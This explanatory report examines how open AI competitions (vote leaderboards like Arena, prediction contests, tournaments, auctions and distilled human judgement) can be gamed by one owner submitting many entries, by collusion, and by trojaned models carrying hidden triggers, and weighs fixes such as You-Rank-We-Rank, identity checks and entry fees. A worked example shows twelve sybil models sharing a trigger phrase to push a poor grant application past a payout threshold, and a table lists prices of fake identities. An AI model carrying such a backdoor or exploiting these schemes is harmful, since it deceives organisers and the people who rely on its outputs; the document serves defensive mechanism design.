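# Collusion and trojaned entries in AI competitions open to anyone

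## What open competitions among AI models are, and how entries can deceive them

An open competition among AI models is a ranking, contest, tournament or market that accepts entries from anyone and rewards the best with money, a place on a public list, or a say in real decisions. The *organiser* sets the rules, scores the entries and uses the result. An *entry* can be a model, a program or a list of answers. The *submitter* is the person or firm that registers the entry, under a true or false name, and the *owner* is whoever controls it. The submitter and owner are usually the same but can differ, and the organiser generally sees only the submitter.

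*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI competition as a task with an objective scoring function on which independent teams make parallel attempts within a fixed period. An organiser can easily publish the scoring function and set a deadline, but ensuring that the teams are independent is harder. One owner may control several teams, or separate teams may collude, and an ordinary score sheet does not record either.

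### Four forms of competition

Leaderboards decided by votes are the most visible form. On the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), a public website for comparing chatbots, 427 models had collected 9,241,799 votes by 22 November 2026. A visitor types a request, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for one before seeing their names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that a statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these votes into ratings much like those in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. The leader in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, was seven points ahead of the next model. On the usual chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a seven-point lead means about 51 wins in 100, so very small advantages can decide the order at the top. The site's listing policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*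 (2026), restricts the leaderboard to models that the public can use and requires at least 1,000 votes for each. However, a provider may first test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels.

In a prediction contest with hidden answers, the organiser scores entries against correct answers that no submitter has seen. Kaggle, a platform owned by Google, hosts many of these contests. One of them, CAFA 5, asked teams to predict the functions of a set of proteins before any laboratory had established them. The organisers received predictions from 1,625 teams and scored them months later against findings that biologists had published in the meantime. CAFA 5 teams submitted a list of answers, but other contests require the model itself. The Konwinski Prize, as Sculley and colleagues describe it, freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on software problems that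 programmers have reported during that time.

Tournaments pit the entries against one another. *Is AI ready to take on The Pokémon TCG?* describes the Pokémon Trading Card Game AI Battle Challenge, which invited teams to submit up to five card-playing programs a day to Kaggle between June and August 2026. The programs played automated matches around the clock, and a live rating ranked them. Because each entry's score in a tournament depends on its opponents, a program that loses on purpose to a chosen opponent changes that opponent's score, which is impossible in a contest like CAFA 5.

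The fourth form is the auction or market in which models bid or trade. In the Supply Chain Management League, or SCML, each submitted program runs a factory in a simulated economy. It negotiates privately with other factories over supplies and sales, and the program with the highest average profit over many simulations wins. The league has run since 2019 as part of ANAC, a competition for negotiating programs, and its organisers are preparing the 2027 edition, according to ANAC's *Supply Chain Management League* (2026).

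### Why organisers let anyone enter

Organisers open competitions to anyone for a practical reason, which is that many teams find more than one team does. Sculley and colleagues cite a Kaggle contest on the stability of mRNA vaccines, in which competitors improved on the best existing predictions by 25 per cent within four weeks. Openness also lets the organiser put a new task to thousands of models at once, before the answers can spread into anyone's training data. Competitors also find the organiser's mistakes quickly, though they can profit from them too. In a contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, the organisers had processed the files in order of their correct label, so competitors could read the answers off the file timestamps. Sculley and colleagues are Kaggle staff and have an interest in the conclusion, but their long list of failures in Kaggle's own contests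 makes their praise easier to believe.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave a more political reason in his February 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. He objects to having a single model, fed with people's instructions, make an institution's decisions when there are a great many of them, such as how to divide a fund among thousands of projects. He argues that the rules of a lasting institution should favour no particular person or outcome, be open to inspection, stay simple and seldom change, and that a large language model meets none of these requirements. Training leaves it with preferences nobody chose, people can't read its weights like a rule book even if they are published, it is immensely complicated, and a better model replaces it every few months.

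He would rather keep the rules simple and fixed and let AIs compete under them. He compares this to markets, where property law is fairly simple and the intelligence comes from the traders. An organiser can then accept any kind of entry (open models, closed models, people working with models) without knowing how it works, as long as checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

An organiser who doesn't need to know what an entry is, or who sent it, will struggle to notice that forty entries came from one office. Rules that hardly ever change also give an attacker time to study them. Prize contests often let organisers change the rules instead. PokeAgent's *Official Competition Rules*, for a contest among programs that play Pokémon, allow the organisers to change the rules, scoring and prizes without notice until the contest ends, and to disqualify teams at any point. This lets the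 organisers respond to tricks nobody foresaw, but sacrifices the neutrality that Buterin wanted.

### Distilled human judgement, step by step

The same essay describes a procedure, *distilled human judgement*, in which most of these difficulties meet. It goes as follows.

1. The organiser draws up a long list of questions of one kind, say a million. They might ask how much credit each piece of software deserves for the success of the programs built on it.
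2. A jury of people answers about a hundred of them, carefully. The jurors may find comparisons easier than absolute figures: did A or B contribute more, and how many times more?
3. Anyone may submit a full list of answers to all million questions, made with AI or by any other method. Submitters do not know which questions the jury has answered.
4. The organiser compares the full lists with the jury's hundred answers and looks for the weighted combination of lists that fits them best. That combination supplies the answers to the whole million.
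5. The same weights divide the reward. A list that makes up 30 per cent of the combination earns 30 per cent of the money.

Least squares is a natural way to carry out the fourth step. Write $x_{kq}$ for the answer of entry $k$ to question $q$, $y_q$ for the jury's answer, and $J$ for the set of questions that the jury answered. The organiser chooses weights $w_k$, none of them negative and all adding up to one, that minimise

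$$\sum_{q \in J} \Big( \sum_k w_k x_{kq} - y_q \Big)^2 .$$

The final answer to any question $q$ is then $\sum_k w_k x_{kq}$, and entry $k$ receives the fraction $w_k$ of the reward.

For example, a jury answers two questions with 10 and 20. One entry answers 8 and 24, and another answers 14 and 12. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3 combine these into exactly 10 and 20, so a $30,000 reward splits into $20,000 and $10,000. On a third question, which the jury skipped, the first entry answers 6 and the second answers 30. The same weights produce a combined answer of 14, which nobody checks.

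The jury needs to answer only a hundred questions because submitters don't know which hundred it will answer, so anyone who wants the reward has to answer every question carefully. Whether the weighted combination also resists an owner who submits extra lists depends on the exact formula. This matters for Deep Funding, the pilots that apply the procedure to open-source software.

Combining lists may not make the answers much better. Sculley and colleagues report that whenever Kaggle combined the submissions to a contest, the result hardly improved on the top entries. If that holds here too, the main argument for combining lists is Buterin's own, that no single model or owner should decide everything. But this argument applies only if the lists have different owners.

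### Three ways to deceive the organiser

In a *Sybil attack*, one participant enters under several false identities to gain more than one identity would allow. The attacker chooses how many entries to submit and under which names. Some may be *clones*, identical or nearly identical copies of one entry. The gain depends on the form of competition. On a leaderboard, several attempts give several chances of a lucky score, and several good places push rivals down the ranking. Where the rules pay each submitter something, the owner collects more money by using more names. In distilled human judgement, the owner hopes for a larger total weight. The attack needs no partner and no special skill. It fails if the organiser can establish who owns each entry, or if the rules are *Sybil-proof*, meaning that extra identities never benefit their owner.

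Knowing the owners does not help against a *ring*, a group of separately owned bidders or submitters who have agreed to collude, because every name in it can be genuine. *Collusion* is coordination among entries or submitters that benefits them at the expense of the organiser or rivals. Colluders control how their entries treat one another, including whom they let win, whose price they accept and which errors they share.

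The negotiation league once measured such gains deliberately. Its main contest places a single copy of each program in a simulated market, so that copies cannot help one another. A separate track, which the organisers dropped in 2024, entered several copies and encouraged them to corner the market together. Under the rules that SCML (2022) announced for that track, a program's score was its performance when it controlled three factories at the same stage of production minus its performance when it controlled one, averaged over several simulations. The difference measures how much coordination adds to ordinary skill. Organisers of other competitions seldom have the single-copy result needed for this comparison. Programs can also coordinate without a ring, a common owner, or any agreement or instruction. This *tacit coordination* can arise, for instance, when separately built pricing programs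 each learn that undercutting the others is unprofitable.

A *backdoor* is behaviour planted in a model that stays dormant until a particular input, the *trigger*, appears. An entry that contains a backdoor or some other concealed function is a *trojaned entry*. The attacker may have only one entry, submitted under their true name and without an accomplice. They control what the entry does on one kind of input, which they chose in advance and the organiser does not know. The backdoor does not improve the entry's score. The attacker wants the entry to score well on merit, and benefits later, when the organiser relies on it and the trigger appears.

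A list of answers cannot contain dormant behaviour, but its owner can get much the same effect by answering 999,999 questions as well as possible and the remaining one in their own favour. A jury that picks 100 questions at random from the million has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking that one.

The three methods are more dangerous in combination. Suppose a grant fund uses distilled human judgement but asks for the models themselves, so that it can also score next year's applications. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the fund pays out at 60. One owner enters twelve models under twelve names and tunes them to err in different directions on ordinary applications, so that they look like the work of different people and their average stays close to the jury's view. All twelve answer 100 whenever an application contains a certain odd phrase. Suppose they get 60 per cent of the total weight between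 them. A poor application that every model would normally score at 20 then gets 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 if it contains the phrase, and the fund pays. One trojaned model with 5 per cent of the weight would have raised the score only to 24. The trigger works because the entries under false names have enough combined weight, and their different errors on ordinary applications keep them from looking like copies.

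### Rules under which honesty pays

Economists call rules *incentive compatible* when each participant does best by reporting truthfully. The strict version requires this whatever the others do, while a weaker version requires it only when the others are truthful too. Many ordinary contests fail even the weaker test. Suppose only first place wins a prize and every forecaster thinks an event is 70 per cent likely. If the others report 70, a forecaster who reports 95 wins outright whenever the event happens, while one who reports 70 only ties with them. The standard considers one participant at a time and counts only the competition's own rewards, so it does not cover someone who enters under five names or has a private interest in one of the answers.

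The classic incentive-compatible rule is the *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If an item is worth 100 to a bidder whose rivals bid 80 and 50, an honest bid of 100 wins at a price of 80. Bidding 90 would win at the same price, and bidding 70 would lose the item and forgo a gain of 20. If the best rival bid were 120, winning would mean paying 20 more than the item is worth. The bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so no bid does better than the true value. This assumes that the bidder can't change the best rival bid. An owner who controls both the 100 and the 80 bids can withdraw the 80 and pay 50.

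Even without any deception, a small change to the rule can remove the guarantee that honest bidding is best. *AuctionNet* (Su, Huo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator of online advertising auctions that was used for a bidding contest with more than 1,500 teams. Its standard rule is the generalised second-price auction, which is common in advertising. Several places on a page are sold at once and, in the usual version, each winner pays about the next bid down. Suppose the top place brings 100 clicks and the second 90, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 2. If all bid honestly, the first pays 8 per click and gains 100 × 2 = 200. If it bid 7 instead, it would drop to the second place, pay 2 per click and gain 90 × 8 = 720. The simulated bidders also have budgets to spread over many auctions, so each multiplies its values by a coefficient that it adjusts over time. An organiser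 who adopts a "second-price" rule for a market of models may therefore get much less honest bidding than the name suggests.

### Prizes and decisions

The harm from a deception depends largely on what happens to the winning entry. If the organiser awards a prize and never uses the entry, the organiser loses the prize money, the cheater gains some undeserved reputation, and honest teams may not return. The prize can be large, though the organiser knows the amount in advance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* (2026) offers $850,000 in total, including $700,000 for the first eligible program with a perfect score. False identities and collusion can help a cheater in such a contest because both can change who gets the prize, but a backdoor adds nothing unless someone runs the winning model again.

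A trigger does the most harm once the organiser puts the winning entry to use, when the size of the loss depends on the decisions the entry affects. The entry's owner can choose when to set off the trigger, and may send it in from outside, as a grant applicant or a customer. Distilled human judgement puts entries to use by design, since their output is the decision. Vote leaderboards come close to this. Arena puts no winner in charge of anything, but its page recommends one model as a "Daily Driver", and readers who follow the advice use that model for their own work.

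Entries can also spread beyond contests that appear only to award prizes. The PokeAgent rules require winners to hand over their code and trained weights within 14 days so that the sponsor can reproduce the result. ARC Prize reserves $75,000 for participants who publish their solutions during the contest, which anyone may then build on. In both cases, a trojaned entry could reach users who took no part in the competition and know only that the entry did well.

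## Ranking entries when one owner can submit many

An organiser first has to decide how to turn results into a ranking. The standard method for vote leaderboards works well when each owner submits one model, but it rewards an owner who submits the same model several times.

### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model gives each entry $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that it beats entry $j$ with probability

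$$\Pr(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}} .$$

An entry half a unit stronger than its opponent should therefore win about 62 per cent of the votes between them. The organiser finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, then multiplies them by about 174 and adds a constant to get chess-style ratings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that these ratings put entries in the same order as counting their wins if every pair receives the same number of votes. The model is more useful when some pairs meet more often than others, because it accounts for the strength of each entry's opponents.

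The ratings are estimates from a limited number of votes. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the formula puts A 70 points ahead. Another hundred visitors might split evenly, which would give A and B equal ratings. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes. For an entry facing opponents of about equal strength, it is roughly 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000.

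### Why a second copy helps

Two copies of one model are equally strong, but different visitors judge them, so each copy's rating has its own random error. The owner can advertise whichever copy is rated higher. On average, the highest-rated of five copies with 1,000 votes each will score about 13 points above the model's true rating, nearly twice the lead that Gemini 4 Carbon held at the top of Arena in November 2026.

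The gain is easiest to calculate when all entries are equally good. Suppose $n$ owners compete, one of them submits $k$ copies and the rest submit one entry each. There are then $k+n-1$ entries, and luck alone decides which comes first. The owner of the copies wins with probability

$$\frac{k}{k+n-1} .$$

If ten owners each submit one equally good entry, each owner wins 10 per cent of the time. An owner who submits five copies while the others submit one entry each wins 5/14 of the time, or about 36 per cent, and fifty copies raise this to 85 per cent. If all ten owners submit five copies, each is back at 10 per cent, but the same voters now have fifty entries to judge. Each entry gets a fifth as many votes and its standard error more than doubles, so the ranking is less accurate.

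Hays and colleagues prove that copying an entry often helps its owner even when entries differ in quality, as real ones do. The copy gives the owner an extra chance of a lucky score, which always helps (the "lottery ticket" effect). It also plays against everyone else, which slightly shifts all the fitted ratings and can help or hurt the owner (the "new competitor" effect). The theorem covers any model with a real chance of coming first on a ranking its owner cares about, unless the owner is already sure to win there. With enough entries and enough votes per pair, the lottery ticket effect outweighs the new competitor effect, so another copy raises the owner's expected reward. The proof assumes that visitors vote exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, so a better statistical model of voters would not remove the problem.

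To estimate the gain, Hays and colleagues took Arena's published ratings of 1 January 2026 and treated them as the models' true strengths. They simulated votes at each leaderboard's average rate, added one to five copies of each model in turn, and recorded the rank of the best copy. A single extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. Gains were largest on the Coding, Expert and Multiturn leaderboards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and for models with many close rivals. Gains were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, where pairs had more votes, and mostly disappeared for the very best and worst models.

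### Copies that only the owner sees

In those simulations, every copy appears on the leaderboard, so a reader might notice five similar names. Readers lose that clue when an owner tests variants privately under anonymous labels, because the owner sees every variant's score and publishes only one.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) traced this practice from outside Arena. Between January and March 2025, the researchers ran a script that collected about 5,800 Arena battles and asked the anonymous models "Who are you?" Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions did not affect the ratings. As a further precaution, the script asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. The researchers used the replies to attribute 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Another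 16 on the image-understanding leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They couldn't attribute 14 models, and a model can be wrong about who made it, so the counts are approximate. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

They also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

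Arena, then called LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so their scores gave no evidence of a difference in quality. This is correct, but the owner gains from such chance differences. LMArena also said that any provider could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

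The more important dispute is over how much an owner gains by choosing the best variant. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but they report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. In LMArena's simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests of identical models with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation supports LMArena, since the best of 50 draws should lie about 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points, above the true score. With only 1,000 votes each, the best of 27 would gain about 22 points. At these vote counts, luck alone can't produce a gain of 100 points from ten variants, but it can easily reorder models that are seven points apart.

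Larger gains require variants that really differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, argues that finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable if the variant is better for users in general, but it may only be better at winning votes. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

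Submitting more variants gives an owner more data as well as more chances at a lucky score. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of Arena's prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. They then trained three versions of a small model on different mixtures of data. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5 per cent of comparisons against a fixed opponent on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts. The version trained on 70 per cent Arena data won 49.9 per cent, though it scored slightly lower on a general knowledge test. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and only 500 prompts, so the experiment doesn't measure how many points such training would add on the live leaderboard.

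### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant, with no option to withdraw it, and to cap private testing at, for example, three variants per provider at a time. Arena did neither, and instead labeled scores that might be inflated. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), dated 27 May, if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score was marked "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. In September, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), Arena replaced this rule with a broader "preliminary" label, which applies to any model that was first tested anonymously, until it has collected "enough" fresh votes.

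Arena now also requires a provider that launches a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and removes the model if the two differ. This addresses the Llama 4 problem, but Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete.

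Fresh votes fully remove the advantage gained by luck only if the organiser discards the old ones. If 1,000 lucky private votes stay in the calculation and 1,000 fresh votes are added, the advantage halves. It is unclear from the policy whether the earlier votes are removed when the label is. An organiser can allow private testing and avoid this problem by starting the public count from zero.

### Tests with fixed questions

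Exact copies are less useful on a test where every entry answers the same questions, because they give the same answers and get the same score, apart from any randomness in the model. Variants still help because they fail on different questions. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 variants can require the same extra margin of proof as 5 to 19 independent attempts, depending on how closely the variants' scores move together.

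An outsider usually doesn't know how many variants an owner tried, so Yang and Chen calculated how many the owner could have tried before a published lead lost its statistical support. They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six fixed tests. One third-placed model's lead over the next model lost its support if its owner had tried three or more variants. But 391 of the 394 leads between neighbouring models lacked support even if each owner had tried only one.

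Choosing a winner from many entries favours luck even when every owner is honest. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *SOTA or Luck?*, using 173 entries to SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew smaller random samples of the tasks, ranked the entries on each sample, and checked how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. After rescaling, they estimated that the two joint leaders' score of 79.2 per cent was about 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

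Xu and colleagues suggest publishing tiers, each made up of entries that the test can't reliably separate. Their top tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries. A copy that scores well by luck gains little reputation from being one of thirteen, but an organiser who splits a prize equally within the tier would pay the owner a share for each copy in it. Arena publishes a range of possible ranks for each model, but also a single rank with no ties.

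Another option is to decide the result on questions that were not used to choose the entry. Kaggle does this by keeping a public leaderboard during a contest and a private one for the final result. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026), one competitor's account of such a contest, reports that the submission with the highest public score, 0.856, was among the author's worst on the private questions, while the best private score, 0.860, went to one that scored only 0.844 in public.

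### You-Rank-We-Rank

Hays and colleagues propose a rule, *You-Rank-We-Rank*, in which each owner says in advance which of their own models is best. This keeps a single ranking and removes most of the reward for submitting copies, without the organiser having to recognise them.

1. Each owner submits any number of models and a list that puts them in order.
2. Visitors vote, and the organiser fits Bradley–Terry ratings as usual.
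3. The organiser goes down each owner's list and lowers any model that has a higher rating than one listed above it. Each model's corrected rating is the lowest among its own fitted rating and those of all the models above it on the list.
4. The organiser ranks all models by their corrected ratings.

Suppose an owner submits three copies of one model, listed in the order X, Y, Z, and they receive ratings of 1475, 1492 and 1483 from the votes. A rival has 1480. Under the ordinary rule, Y wins. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, Y and Z both drop to 1475 and the rival wins. The owner's best corrected rating is always that of X, the model at the top of the list. The owner had to choose X before seeing the votes, and because the copies are identical, X was no more likely than the others to get a lucky rating. Submitting two extra copies therefore doesn't improve the owner's chance of first place.

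The guarantee is approximate because copies still shift everyone's ratings through the new competitor effect. Hays and colleagues prove an upper bound on what an owner can gain by submitting anything other than one copy of each distinct model. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves it. In their simulations on Arena data, copies gained nothing on average, though some models still rose by up to about two places. The correction also made the ranking more accurate, because owners' knowledge of their own models cancelled some of the noise. Accuracy still improved when the owners' lists contained a fair number of mistakes.

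Owners sometimes have a reason to misreport the order. Suppose an owner has a closed model and a slightly weaker open one, and mainly wants to win the ranking of open models. If the owner honestly lists the closed model first, an unlucky score for it would also lower the open model's rating, so the owner does better to list the open model first. This caps the closed model's rating at the open model's, and no number of votes will correct the error.

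Hays and colleagues offer two fixes. The organiser can ignore an owner's order of two models when the votes already separate them clearly, so a false order stops mattering as votes accumulate. The organiser can instead apply the correction separately within each ranking, so a closed model never affects the ranking of open ones. An owner who submits one copy of each model then has no reason to lie, but the same two models may appear in different orders in different rankings.

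Two other weaknesses matter more on a live leaderboard. The proof assumes all entries arrive at once. When a leaderboard accepts entries continuously, an owner can submit one copy, wait for its score, then submit another and list it above the first, repeating this until a copy scores well by chance. The organiser can't simply ban new entries from the top of an owner's list, because a real improvement belongs there.

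The guarantee also applies only to first place. If the rival in the earlier example had scored 1470, the three copies would have taken the top three places and pushed the rival from second to fourth. An owner who wants to fill the first page, or to keep a competitor off it, still gains from copying.

### The same copies under separate names

You-Rank-We-Rank corrects ratings only within one producer's list. Hays and colleagues took each model's producer from Arena's records and assumed they were correct. An owner who registers five copies under five producers submits five lists with one model each. No model has another above it on its list, so the organiser lowers no ratings, and the ranking is the same as under the ordinary rule.

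The earlier formula shows how much protection remains. Suppose again that all entries are equally good, and that one owner uses $g$ names with any number of copies under each. Only the model at the top of each list can win, so the owner's chance is

$$\frac{g}{g+n-1} .$$

With ten owners, one who enters a hundred copies under one name wins 10 per cent of the time, while one who enters five copies under five names wins 36 per cent. The rule removes the advantage of entering extra copies under one name, but not the advantage of using extra names. A cap of three variants per provider has the same weakness, since an owner with five names can enter fifteen variants. So does publishing every result, because readers can't tell which results come from the same owner.

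How much the rule helps therefore depends on how hard it is to enter under another name. Arena lists only models that the public can use and requires access to them for at least 30 days, so inventing five providers takes some work. In a contest that requires only an account, inventing them may take minutes. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* describes how competitors can repackage one high-scoring adapter, a small set of extra weights for a common model, as many submissions that look independent, although its author did not measure whether this affected the contest. You-Rank-We-Rank can't recognise such submissions as copies, so an organiser who adopts it still has to find out who owns each entry.

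## Establishing who owns each entry

You-Rank-We-Rank and caps on variants work only if the organiser knows which entries share an owner. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that a system can't establish this by itself. He was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files and run calculations for one another, but the argument applies to any system whose only information about its participants comes from the messages they send.

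### Douceur's argument

In Douceur's model, a computer that receives messages sees only identities, such as account names, and must decide whether two of them belong to different participants. It can ask a trusted authority, test the identities directly, or let identities it has already accepted vouch for new ones. Douceur shows that the last two methods fail when there is no trusted authority.

A direct test has to be a task that one participant can't do twice at once. For example, each identity might have to solve its own computational puzzle within a minute. The puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so someone with 50 times as much computing power can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and pass as 50 people. An organiser who asks every submitter to train a model within a week has the same problem. If a student with one graphics processor can manage it, a company with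 500 processors can train 500 models.

The organiser also has to test every account at the same moment. If accounts are tested as they arrive, one computer can pass the test for one account on Monday and for another on Tuesday, and so on without limit. A leaderboard that accepts entries all year has this problem.

Vouching makes matters worse, because if a new account needs three existing accounts to vouch for it, an owner who gets three accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. An owner who can pass the direct test for only one account at a time may still get several accepted if the honest members run their tests at different times. With thirty honest members, the owner can present a different account to each group of three and get ten accepted.

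Douceur concludes that a system without an authority can exclude false identities only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and each identity needs more vouchers than there are dishonest participants. He considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system.

The remaining option is a trusted authority, which can be the organiser or someone the organiser hires. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for an authority to ensure that each participant gets only one identity. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and the authority must also find and cancel stolen identities.

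### What a false identity costs

Most online services check much less than that. The most common check is a code sent by text message to a phone number. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to receive these codes for fake accounts on more than 500 platforms. Stricter services ask for a scan of an identity document and a matching selfie. Biometric Update's *Dark web identity trading in cheap ‘full identity packs’ undermine biometric security* gives prices for such scans and selfies, collected from 25 illegal markets and forums by AMLTRIX, an anti-money-laundering firm. The Independent reported further prices from AMLTRIX. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Web fraud enters a new age* on invented identities that can pass the checks banks make on new customers.

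| What the buyer gets | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Phone verification in Russia, the UK or the US | $0.08, $0.10 or $0.26 | University of Cambridge |
| Phone verification in Australia or Japan | $3.24 or $4.93 | University of Cambridge |
| Identity document scan with matching selfie | $20–$100 | Biometric Update |
| Complete invented identity | from $200 | Fadilpašić |
| Cryptocurrency account that has already passed an identity check | $200–$400 | Biometric Update |
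| UK business bank account that has already passed an identity check | £900–£2,000 | The Independent |

The phone prices are averages for the year to July 2025. The others are mostly asking prices, and some sellers deliver nothing. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21 per cent of the time and another's more than 90 per cent. Buyers pay roughly ten times as much for an account that has already passed verification as for document scans, which AMLTRIX attributes to the many criminals who fail live video checks themselves. A live check therefore seems to raise the price of a false name from tens of dollars to hundreds, but false names remain on sale. A seller's page described in DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* even offers accounts that have cleared China's national real-name check.

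*Proof of personhood* is a stricter check, in which an issuer gives each living person one credential, typically after comparing a scan of their face or iris with everyone else's. The issuer doesn't have to record a name. The check stops one person from registering twice, but not from using a credential that somebody else has sold or lent them.

### Friends, disclosure and caps

Borrowing real people's identities is the cheapest way around all these checks. For example, an owner asks four friends to each enter a model that the owner has supplied, so every name, face and phone number is genuine. A UN report of September 2025, quoted by SecurityBrief Asia, found the same practice in organised fraud, where bank accounts are often in "fake, stolen, or borrowed identities". The owner need not pay anything in advance, since a friend may accept a share of any winnings. The main deterrent is that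 a friend whose entry wins legally holds the prize and could keep it.

Organisers can require submitters to disclose who controls and funds each entry. Dishonest owners will lie, but a signed false statement gives the organiser clear grounds for withholding a prize if the lie is discovered later. If the organiser asks only the winner for identification, someone with five anonymous accounts can produce a passport for whichever one wins. The organiser therefore has to record a legal name for every account at registration, even if it checks only the winners' documents.

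Entry caps depend on these checks, because an entrant who registers under several names gets a separate allowance for each. Even if the checks miss some of these entrants, caps reduce the number of entries the organiser has to score and stop honest teams from filling the leaderboard with variants.

### The fee that deters a second copy

An entry fee makes every extra name cost something, even when the name belongs to a real friend. Suppose a prize $V$ goes to one of $n$ equally good entries, each with a different owner, and one owner considers adding a copy. By the formula for copies in the previous section, the owner's chance of winning rises from $1/n$ to $2/(n+1)$. The copy is therefore worth

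$$V\left(\frac{2}{n+1}-\frac{1}{n}\right)=\frac{V(n-1)}{n(n+1)} .$$

An entry fee deters a second copy if it exceeds what that copy adds to the entrant's expected winnings. The same fee deters further copies, since each adds less than the one before. With a prize of $30,000 and 30 entrants, the fee must exceed about $935.

However, an honest entrant's expected prize is only $1,000, so the fee leaves them about $65. Anyone whose work on the entry is worth more than that has no financial reason to enter. As people leave, a second copy becomes worth more, reaching $2,455 with ten entrants left, so the fee has to rise. In general, with $n$ entrants, the fee must be at least $(n-1)/(n+1)$ of the expected prize, which is two thirds with five entrants and 98 per cent with a hundred.

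Adding the entry fees to the prize does little to deter people from submitting many entries. An owner with $k$ entries out of $m$ pays $k$ fees and has a $k/m$ chance of winning all $m$ of them, so on average they get back what they paid. The fees then deter only owners who can't afford the risk. To deter the others, organizers have to send the money somewhere other than to the winner.

Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, analyse the same problem for any cost of an identity. A player who reports $x$ identities while everyone else together reports $y$ expects

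$$U(x,y)=\frac{Rx}{x+y}-cx ,$$

where $R$ is the reward and $c$ the cost of each identity. In their example, $R$ is 10, $c$ is 0.1 and $y$ is 3. One identity yields 2.4 and two yield 3.8, so the player cheats. The second identity adds 1.5 to the expected reward, and only a cost above 1.5 would deter it. The $935 fee is this same step from $x=1$ to $x=2$, with $y=n-1$.

They observe that most researchers who design auctions and other mechanisms implicitly treat false identities as infinitely expensive, while most who study false-name bidding treat them as free. The prices above fall in between, and an organiser can use them in the formula. Suppose the $30,000 contest charges no fee but requires an identity check that costs $400 per name to defeat. An owner facing 29 honest rivals does best with 18 entries, which have a 38 per cent chance of winning. After paying for 17 false names, the owner's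 expected profit is about $4,700, compared with $1,000 for entering honestly. If a name costs $100, the best number of entries is 64. But with a $1,000 prize and the same 30 entrants, a second entry adds only $31 to the owner's expected winnings, less than the $45 to $100 that Biometric Update gives as the price of an American document scan and selfie. An ordinary identity check may therefore deter false entries in a small contest but not in a large one.

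The calculation changes if all thirty owners buy names. If the price of a name is constant and low enough for everyone to want several, then in the standard solution of this game the owners together spend $V(n-1)/n$, or $29,000 for a $30,000 prize. A lower price doesn't change that total and only adds entries to judge. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna add that the price may not stay constant if owners buy from the same sellers, because demand can push it up. The Cambridge researchers saw a similar effect before national elections, when the price of verifying fake Telegram and WhatsApp accounts rose by an average of 12 and 15 per cent.

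A fee is also a resource test in Douceur's sense, except that the resource is money. If a fee is low enough for a student to pay once, a company can pay it hundreds of times. A fee also doesn't deter owners who stand to gain outside the contest. For example, $935 per entry is little to someone who hopes to use trojaned entries to steer a million-dollar grant.

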